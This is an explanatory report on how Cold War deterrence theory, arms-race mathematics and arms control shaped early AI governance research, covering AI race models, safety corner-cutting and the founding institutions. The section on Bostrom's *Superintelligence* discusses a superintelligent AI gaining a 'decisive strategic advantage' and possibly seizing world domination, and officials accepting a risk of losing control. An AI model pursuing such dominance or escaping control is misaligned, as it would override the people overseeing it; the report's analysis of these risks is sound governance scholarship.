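# Nuclear strategy and arms control as a template for early AI governance research

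## Nuclear strategy and arms control, 1945–1991

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the study and practice of the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Between about 2013 and 2022, the field's first researchers took much of their vocabulary from Cold War strategic studies, in which mostly American scholars worked out how rival states might live with nuclear weapons. They borrowed mathematical models of arms races, the logic of deterrence, the comparison of attack with defense, theories of accidents, and plans for inspection and international control. How well each of these suits AI depends partly on how it worked when applied to nuclear weapons, so this report covers the nuclear history first.

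### Deterrence and the fear of being hit first

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Before long each country could wreck the other's cities, and neither could count on stopping an attack. Bernard Brodie, one of the earliest American strategists of the bomb, argued that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, now had to exist mainly to avert them. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis sees this change as the opening for arms control, because two enemies who both want to avert a war have something to cooperate about.

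Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a theory of deterrence as a theory of "the skillful nonuse of military forces". A threat works only if the other side believes it, and that depends on how much carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. Strategists were therefore interested in commitments such as a "trip wire", a small force placed in an invader's path so that its destruction would draw its own government into the war. A threat also needs an unspoken promise to hold back if the other side does. An enemy has trouble believing that promise from a state that could disarm it in one surprise attack.

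Strategists came to care less about how many nuclear weapons a state had than about how many would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose that two states, A and B, both lack it because they keep their missiles on open launch pads, where an incoming salvo would destroy most of them. Neither wants war. During a crisis, A's radar shows something ambiguous, and A's leaders reason that B may be about to fire, if only because B fears that A is. If they wait and B fires, they lose most of the missiles they would have used to retaliate, whereas they would suffer less if they fired first. B's leaders are reasoning the same way about A.

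Schelling illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other will. In his numerical version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a state that strikes by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5, and each gets 0 if both strike at once. With these payoffs, neither side would attack an opponent that was certain not to attack. But if there is a probability P that the opponent attacks anyway, through error or irrationality, then waiting is worth (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5) and striking is worth (1 − P) × 0.5, so waiting is better only if P is below one half. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, waiting is better only if P < 1 − h.

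The value of h depends on the quality of the missiles. If a first salvo would all but disarm the enemy, h is close to the value of peace, say 0.9, and a suspicion of just over one in ten is enough to make a peaceful government fire. If the enemy's missiles are in undetectable submarines, h might be 0.1, and the same government can hold its fire unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming. Schelling used 0.5; the other two values only illustrate his formula. One unreliable party can be enough to make both sides attack. When Schelling set P at 0.8 for one player and 0.2 for the other, the steadier player attacked in anticipation, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacked too.

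Schelling had expected a spiral in which "he thinks that we think that he will attack" raised the danger step by step, but his model did not produce one. Whether calculating players shoot depends only on whether their basic fear is large enough, and fears about the other side's fears add nothing. He recovered the spiral only when he dropped calculation and assumed that people grow more likely to shoot as they grow nervous. He had also assumed that both sides know the two probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a real crisis. Despite these caveats, his advice still holds that a state can make itself safer by protecting its enemy's weapons from its own attack, an idea that sounded odd at the time. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford it.

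The goal of this advice is strategic stability, a condition in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more arms.

### Two theories of how wars start

The missile example illustrates a more general problem, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. A state builds a missile shield to protect its cities, but the shield looks to its rival like part of a plan for a first strike, since it would stop the few missiles the rival had left to retaliate with. The rival therefore builds more missiles. Jervis adds that each side tends to misread how the other sees its moves, which speeds up the process.

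He also points out that deterrence theory gives nearly the opposite account of war, in which weakness leads to war because an aggressor sees no credible threat and goes ahead. The usual example for the spiral theory is the outbreak of war in 1914, though Jervis warns that the history is ambiguous, and the usual example for deterrence is Britain's conciliation of Germany before 1939. The same strategists often held both theories. Schelling worried about missing reassurances when he wrote about arms control and about missing threats when he wrote about deterrence. The two theories are compatible in principle, since a state can threaten and reassure at once, but a government still has to decide whether a new missile will calm its rival or alarm it. That depends on what sort of rival it has, which models with two interchangeable players don't address.

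Critics asked how the United States could threaten all-out war to protect Western Europe if starting one would be suicide for either superpower. Glenn Snyder called this problem the "stability-instability paradox": stability at the nuclear level may make smaller wars more likely. Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept that much stability. Jervis's reply rests on another of Schelling's ideas, the threat that leaves something to chance. Leaders do not fully control a war once it begins, so even a small fight carries some risk of a nuclear one, and that risk deters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident helped convince President Kennedy that the crisis had to end. Jervis's reply is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on the same loss of control that arms control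 was supposed to reduce.

### What arms control was for

Arms control means agreed or tacit limits on the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, whereas disarmament aims at having few weapons or none. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia article, reports that academic specialists began to prefer the term "arms control" in the early 1950s because "disarmament" was vague and carried utopian expectations. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprinted 1960 essay, complained that officials still talked as if the number of weapons could only go up or down. He thought it an open question whether enemies should negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. Elsewhere, he noted that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual answer on whether to limit missiles, because enough of them must survive a first strike to make retaliation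 hurt.

The standard statement of aims is in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, summarizes the three:

- to make war less likely, above all a war that neither side wants;
- to make war less destructive if it comes;
- to lower the cost and the risks of the competition in arms.

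These aims can conflict. Weapons that can hit only cities would do terrible harm in a war, but they tempt nobody to strike first, and Schelling accepted that such "inhumane" weapons gain a certain virtue for that reason. He also warned that arms control might cost money, since well-protected missiles are expensive. By 1976 Brodie doubted most of the program. He thought a war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely, that arms control could do little to change the risk, and that only very low numbers of weapons would make such a war less destructive. Saving money was the aim he liked best. If Brodie was right about the low risk, much of the theory addressed a problem that deterrence had already solved. Historians cannot tell from the record whether he was right, because the absence of a war does not show how close one came.

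Two further claims in Schelling's 1960 essay matter for later attempts to apply arms control to new fields. First, he argued that the common interest does not depend on trust and does not always need a treaty. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which no signed agreement required and which apparently held because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did. Second, he argued that judging whether a weapon is stabilizing takes careful analysis, and that the analysis goes out of date. A satellite that gives warning of attack one year may help an attacker find targets the next.

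### The agreements and what is left of them

| Year | Step | What it did | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | American proposals to put dangerous atomic work under an international body | Failed |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert material to weapons | Still at work |
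| 1963 | Hotline | Direct link between Washington and Moscow for crises | Still exists |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Members without nuclear weapons undertook not to acquire them; the five recognized nuclear powers undertook to pursue disarmament talks | In force since 1970; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| 1972 | SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | Froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers | Ran out in 1977 |
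| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Held each side to two sites for missile defense, later one | United States left in 2002 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States left in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | Cut both sides' long-range arsenals | Expired in 2009 |

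The first negotiations over nuclear arms control failed. According to Wu's (1972) study for the U.S. Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival proposals to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission within five days of each other in June 1946 and barely changed their positions afterwards. The commission acknowledged a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet test.

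Later agreements were narrower, and verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, developed slowly. For SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side relied on its own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. A Stimson Center (1998) handbook traces the first mandatory on-site inspections between the blocs to the 1986 Stockholm accord, which dealt with large military exercises. The INF Treaty and START I then extended on-site inspections to missiles.

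To explain why the two superpowers achieved this much, Lamberth and Scharre stress that only two countries were indispensable to Cold War arms control, and that these treaties limited what states built in peacetime, which is easier than limiting what they do in battle. Jervis gives much of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev. Obstacles that had looked enormous under earlier Soviet leaders vanished as the Soviet system liberalized, and he thinks this did more for arms control than technical breakthroughs or intellectual ingenuity. On this reading, strategists knew which agreements were worth having long before politics made the largest of them possible.

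None of the four agreements by which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals is still in force. New START, a successor to START I, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired on February 5, 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year, and that China refused to join any talks at that stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. However, SALT I expired in 1977, and both sides kept observing its limits afterward. Something similar may be happening again. The Russian foreign minister told parliament on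 February 11 that Russia would respect the New START limits for as long as the United States did. Later in 2026, before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump was still seeking a treaty with both Russia and China, and Beijing still thought it too early.

### AI governance around 2015

Around 2015, AI governance was more a small circle of researchers than a discipline, and many of them called their subject "AI strategy" or "AI policy". While their colleagues in technical AI safety worked on how to make a machine do what its makers intend, they studied what governments and companies would do as machines became more capable. In particular, they asked whether rivals would cut precautions to get ahead of each other, and whether those rivals could agree not to.

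Nuclear strategy appealed to early AI governance researchers partly because it studied how enemies who distrust one another can still restrain themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, lists other attractions. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and competition between the United States and China recalled the earlier rivalry with the Soviet Union. The timing also seemed similar. Between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, scientists knew that a terrible weapon was possible but had not yet built one, and researchers who expected AI to match or surpass human abilities thought they were living through a similar period.

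Hatz chose her 43 works for their nuclear content, so the number does not measure how common nuclear comparisons were in AI governance. Other people used different models, and she notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. Still, researchers were drawing on nuclear history in the field's first years. One of the earliest works in her review is Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Grace judged that his success was limited or ambiguous at best.

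## Arms-race models: from Richardson's equations to the AI race model of 2013

An arms race is a military build-up in which rivals react to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker, began describing this reaction with equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Most scholars did not encounter his model until 1960, when *Arms and Insecurity* was published after his death. In 2013, three researchers modeled a race to build AI. They used the term "arms race" but none of Richardson's mathematics, and the two models work quite differently.

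### Richardson's equations

Take two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y. In Richardson's model these levels change over time t as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. A builds faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A down, because a large stock of weapons is expensive to keep. The constant g is grievance, which leads a dissatisfied country to arm even when its rival has no weapons. It is negative for a contented country. In B's equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants.

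The race settles if ab is greater than kl. Suppose that B adds one unit of arms. A builds until its fatigue balances its fear, which takes k/a units. B responds to each of those with l/b units, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/ab. If ab exceeds kl, that is less than one unit, and each round of reactions is smaller than the last until both countries stop. If kl is larger, each round is bigger than the last. With k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, both countries level off at one unit of arms. If k and l rise to 3 and nothing else changes, both build without limit.

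*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives the formal proof. It measures each country's arms from the balance point and combines the two equations into one. Deviations then grow or shrink at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both rates are negative when ab > kl, so deviations die out, and one rate is positive when ab < kl.

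Grievance does not appear in this condition, so two contented countries can still race if they react strongly to each other and start with enough weapons. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. His reaction coefficients express this security dilemma mathematically. But grievance matters for disarmament, because if both countries scrap all their arms while g and h are still positive, both immediately start rearming.

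Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defense budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances were alike, the model implies that the yearly increase in the total rises linearly with the total. Richardson's four data points lay very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year. That slope estimates k − a, and a positive value means an unstable race.

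Four data points are a weak test, and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why better data have not settled the matter. Growth in arms spending can accelerate because of each country's own weapons industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. The fatigue coefficient might equally measure bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves toward a planned level, and statistical estimation can't separate these explanations. Surveys of the research find little evidence that stable equations of Richardson's kind describe real military spending. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson himself offered the equations as a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", not as a law.

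### The race to build the first AI

Unlike the nations in Richardson's equations, the teams in the AI race model choose their actions deliberately. In *Racing to the precipice*, a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

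The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The capability range µ sets how much skill counts compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one that way when µ is 10, but almost any team can when µ is 0.1.

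Under three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, more than losing. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

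In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, x. A strong team will probably win without cutting corners, so cutting them mostly endangers the prize. Safety therefore rises with capability, as s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A disaster becomes likely only when even the best team is weak. When µ is below en − e + 1, the overall risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). The report prints the numerator of that fraction as "µn", meaning µ times n.

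With **public information**, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. The runner-up would then win an AI that works with probability at most s − Δ, while staying behind gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. It prefers to stay behind if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. When the two strongest teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, a further term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), is added.

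With µ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

More enmity raises the risk in every case, and at this value of µ, adding teams does too. When skill matters much more, extra teams can reduce the risk. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and private information, the risk is about 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. In the model, teams are always safest when they have no information, and whether private or public information is worse depends on the enmity.

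The teams lose by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) who both took full precautions would each expect 0.5, a 50% chance of building a working AI. When they race with private information and µ = 1.5, each expects 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues used these results to argue that teams should merge, share technology and agree on common aims, and they suggested steering research toward approaches in which reckless teams gain little. They thought the no-information case was close to reality in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That case describes the field less well now that companies publish benchmark scores for each new model.

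### What the 2013 model shares with Richardson's

In both models, rivals respond to one another and may reach an outcome none of them wanted, and a few coefficients determine how bad it is. The models have little else in common. Richardson modeled countries that accumulate weapons, and he feared a war between them. Armstrong and colleagues modeled AI teams that cut safety precautions, and they feared an accident with the winning team's AI. The AI race ends when one team wins, whereas arms races, as Smith notes, have no finish line.

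None of the seven references in the 2013 report models an arms race; they cover AI and the hazards of information. The Cold War model it most resembles is Schelling's surprise-attack game, in which two rational players who both prefer peace may attack because of what the other might do. Later modelers drew on the study of arms races and on the economics of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Most of them use the term "technology race", and whether the real competition in AI should be called an "arms race" became a separate dispute.

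The 2013 model is better described as a race to the bottom on safety, in which each developer cuts precautions because the others do. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to companies in 2019. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that credits them, argues that when one company trims its testing to launch sooner, the others match it. All of them end up with less safety than they would like and roughly the same places in the race.

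### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, whereas a real developer can wait, learn more and then decide. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two rival states that option. Each state gains technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In every period it can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The closer a version is to the limit of a state's knowledge, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

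Suppose one state is a step ahead and enmity is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Above 17 percent, the state that is behind judges it too dangerous and holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader holds back too. An engineering improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely, because the laggard then deploys too. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough that both states deploy it, further safety work reduces the danger. The more hostile the rivals are, the higher the risk at which both deploy.

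These percentages come from invented parameters and describe the least dangerous equilibrium when the model has several, so they are of little use as a forecast. They do show that a government can't assume every safety result it publishes will reduce the total risk, because the result also changes who is willing to deploy.

The same model qualifies the 2013 finding that a race is most dangerous when teams are level. At moderate enmity, a laggard tends not to cut corners until it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. At high enmity, a laggard that is only slightly behind cuts corners to have any chance of winning, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who can win only by cheating. Hatz's review describes the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which is only half of the result.

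Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every team felt the same enmity toward every other, which they acknowledged was a simplification. Stafford and colleagues observe that Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to beat an American weapon, while Russia might. If enmity varies that much, we learn less from counting the competitors than from knowing which of them fear each other. One hostile government may add much more danger than a third company in a friendly country.

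### How much a small lead is worth

In 2013 the highest score always won, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and more than 99 percent when m = 10. The 2013 rule is the extreme case, which the formula approaches as m grows without limit.

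The change weakens the earlier warning about information. Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer if the two are far apart, or more dangerous if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly decides the race, so public information is usually safer than private information. In their model, the loser can also cause a disaster, which the 2013 model ruled out. The more the loser's carelessness matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes.

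Nobody has measured m for AI, and many of the disagreements about these models are about its value. If the first company to reach some threshold could use its AI to extend its lead over everyone else, m would be high, and the pessimistic results of the 2013 model would hold. If a rival can release a similar product a few months later, m is low.

Recent work also makes secrecy look worse than it did in 2013. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the older argument to the United States and China, and argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Officials who fear falling behind might also come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can pace themselves, but this is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because a firm that slows down wants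 to see that its rival has slowed too. Ignorance reduces the danger in the 2013 model because nobody in it can make an agreement.

### Who bears the disaster, and who could stop the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a similar assumption that a larger catastrophe would not deter anyone from going ahead. Ordinary investment theory advises a firm to delay an irreversible and very risky project, because waiting avoids the loss. But waiting does not avoid a catastrophe that a rival may cause anyway. If the harm is the same whoever triggers it, it does not affect the choice between going ahead now and going ahead later.

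That reasoning holds only if the rival would go ahead regardless, with the same chance of disaster. If a company believes that it would be more careful than its rival, or that its own delay would lead the rival to delay, the risk of catastrophe again affects its decision. In the 2013 model this risk always affects the teams' decisions, because the winner's own precautions determine whether the AI works, so the teams usually keep some precautions.

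Corner-cutting does not depend on shared harm, though. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues model a race in which teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance one step at a time, while teams that ignore them advance faster but run a risk that falls only on themselves. Unsafe development can still spread, and the main results hold when the harm also reaches other players.

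Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two causes, the contest for commercial leadership and each company's disregard for most of the harm to others. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. The period that matters runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies take 18 months to get through it and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, and the disregard for harm explains the rest. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's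 share falls to 44 percent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as an illustrative scenario. The strength of the contest wasn't measured independently either. Gan set it so that racing companies would choose to spend half of their computing power on research, and if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that behavior. The result therefore applies only if companies are racing this hard and the danger is this large. In that case, ordinary impatience can't explain the racing, and the prize for winning probably does.

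In the models since 2013, the teams' main choice is how careful to be. In Gan's model, however, most of the reduction in risk comes from slowing down, which gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. If every company raises the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent but keeps racing, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

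Armstrong and colleagues mentioned agreements that could move teams away from the equilibrium, but included none in their model. Gan's common rule is such an agreement, and its effect depends on how many companies it binds. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Open publication would do better than the accord, at least if every company shared each discovery at once so that nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain between two rivals in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line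 of work. For some gaps between the rivals, the bargain can hold without an outside enforcer.

### Evidence that racing reduces precautions

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down, which is not always true. Customers avoid products that leak their data or give dangerous advice, and some of the work that makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful. Competition can improve safety of that kind. The models apply to the other precautions, which protect people who are not customers or guard against failures no customer has yet seen. Companies get little commercial return on those, so these are the precautions competition is most likely to reduce.

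Nuclear history has clear cases of governments trading safety for readiness. Stafford and colleagues cite President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command", but accepted it so that a breakdown in communications would not leave his forces helpless. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, is a less clear example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But the physicists did investigate despite the pressure, and their calculations showed that the danger was improbable, though some of them stayed nervous until the test.

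The evidence for AI is thinner. Han and colleagues built a model in 2019 because they judged that there was not yet enough data to study the race directly, and the later models still rely on assumed or illustrative numbers. Stafford and colleagues, citing press coverage of a whistleblower's claims, say Facebook knowingly used algorithms that promoted angry content to protect its shrinking market share. Even if the claims are accurate, the case concerns a harmful product rather than neglected research into controlling powerful AI.

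The nearest thing to direct evidence is testimony. In 2024 several well-known safety researchers left leading AI companies, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites their complaint that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They had seen the decisions from inside, which gives the complaint some weight. But people who resign in protest are not representative of staff, and a company whose managers doubt the danger may neglect safety even without a competitor. Executives have also argued in public that a company that slows its research may lose its lead to a rival. The models describe the same incentive, but a company that wants to move fast has reason to make this argument whether or not it is true.

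## The scholars and think tanks who built early AI governance, 2014–2019

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which published the 2013 race model, at Oxford in 2005. He hired mostly philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes him as wanting "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work in areas that had no clear method yet. Specialists in war and arms control did not arrive in numbers until about 2017, after Bostrom had described part of AI governance in their terms.

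### The strategic chapters of *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of that book concerns how a machine far more capable than people might behave and how its makers could control it. Four chapters deal with speed, power and rivalry, and early AI governance researchers treated them as introductory reading.

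In the chapter on speed, Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence, I, as dI/dt = O/R. O is optimization power, roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. O grows slowly while people do the work, then rises with I once the system does most of it. If O = cI for some constant c, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I and intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. The case for a sudden takeoff therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which nobody knew in 2014.

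The speed of the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence determines how much a lead matters. If the climb takes a few days, a project six months ahead finishes before the runner-up starts, but if it takes decades, the two climb side by side. Bostrom called a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and he asked whether the winner would use it. His main precedent was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, when the United States could have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike to prevent a Soviet bomb, or traded its monopoly for a strong world government, but did neither. He thought that much of what restrains human leaders, such as doubt, risk aversion and internal quarrels, might restrain an AI less. His argument concerns the period after a system takes over most of its own improvement, so the fact that leading AI companies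 have so far stayed fairly close to one another does not refute it.

The remaining two chapters draw on a wider range of subjects. One covers a scenario in which no project wins outright, and most of its reasoning is economic. Bostrom compared human workers with American horses, whose numbers collapsed once machines could do their work more cheaply. The other chapter covers present-day strategy and discusses the 2013 race model. In it, Bostrom proposed that researchers try to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing dangerous ones. He wanted to act before the dangerous technology existed, unlike Cold War strategists, who had looked for ways to make existing arsenals less dangerous.

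### The Oxford group

FHI could not have hired many specialists before the book appeared. By Sandberg's account, 60 percent of its money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, endowed by the technology author James Martin, 20 percent from the reinsurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute grew to about 40 staff.

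Allan Dafoe set up its Governance of AI Program in 2017. He was a political scientist at Yale who had worked on the liberal peace, the tendency of liberal states not to fight each other, and on reputation and honor as motives for war. His new colleagues were already interested in nuclear history. They held their seminars in a room named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing an accidental nuclear war in 1983. The room across the hallway was named after Vasili Arkhipov, who prevented a launch from a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

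The concepts also spread through teaching. In May 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, another Yale political scientist, ran a two-week research bootcamp on arms control and arms races. The resulting reading list, Zwetsloot (2018), in *Syllabus*, includes Schelling on bargaining and arms control, Jervis on the security dilemma, and James Fearon on why bargaining between states fails. It was meant for newcomers from both AI and international relations. Zwetsloot noted that almost none of the theoretical readings mention AI, but he thought them highly relevant if avoiding catastrophe would require international cooperation. He also warned that the list leaned heavily toward Western perspectives and included little on economic competition or domestic politics.

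### Washington, Cambridge and Stockholm

Other institutions came to AI from defense policy. In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan. The paper compared AI with four technologies that governments had tried to manage: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology. Allen and Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI and then directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

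Paul Scharre was the main author at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that takes money from defense contractors and foundations. He had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and had led the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. He worked with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studied how new military technology spreads. In 2018, CNAS published *Technology Roulette* by Richard Danzig, a lawyer and former Secretary of the Navy, on the danger of losing control of technologies that many militaries pursue at once.

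In 2019, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which had also become FHI's largest funder and paid for some of Danzig's work. Open Philanthropy was the closest thing the field had to a common funder, and it was more interested in catastrophic risks than in defense.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. An FHI administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director, and the two institutes shared people and projects. In 2019 Shahar Avin of CSER led the design of *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, in the Petrov room at Oxford.

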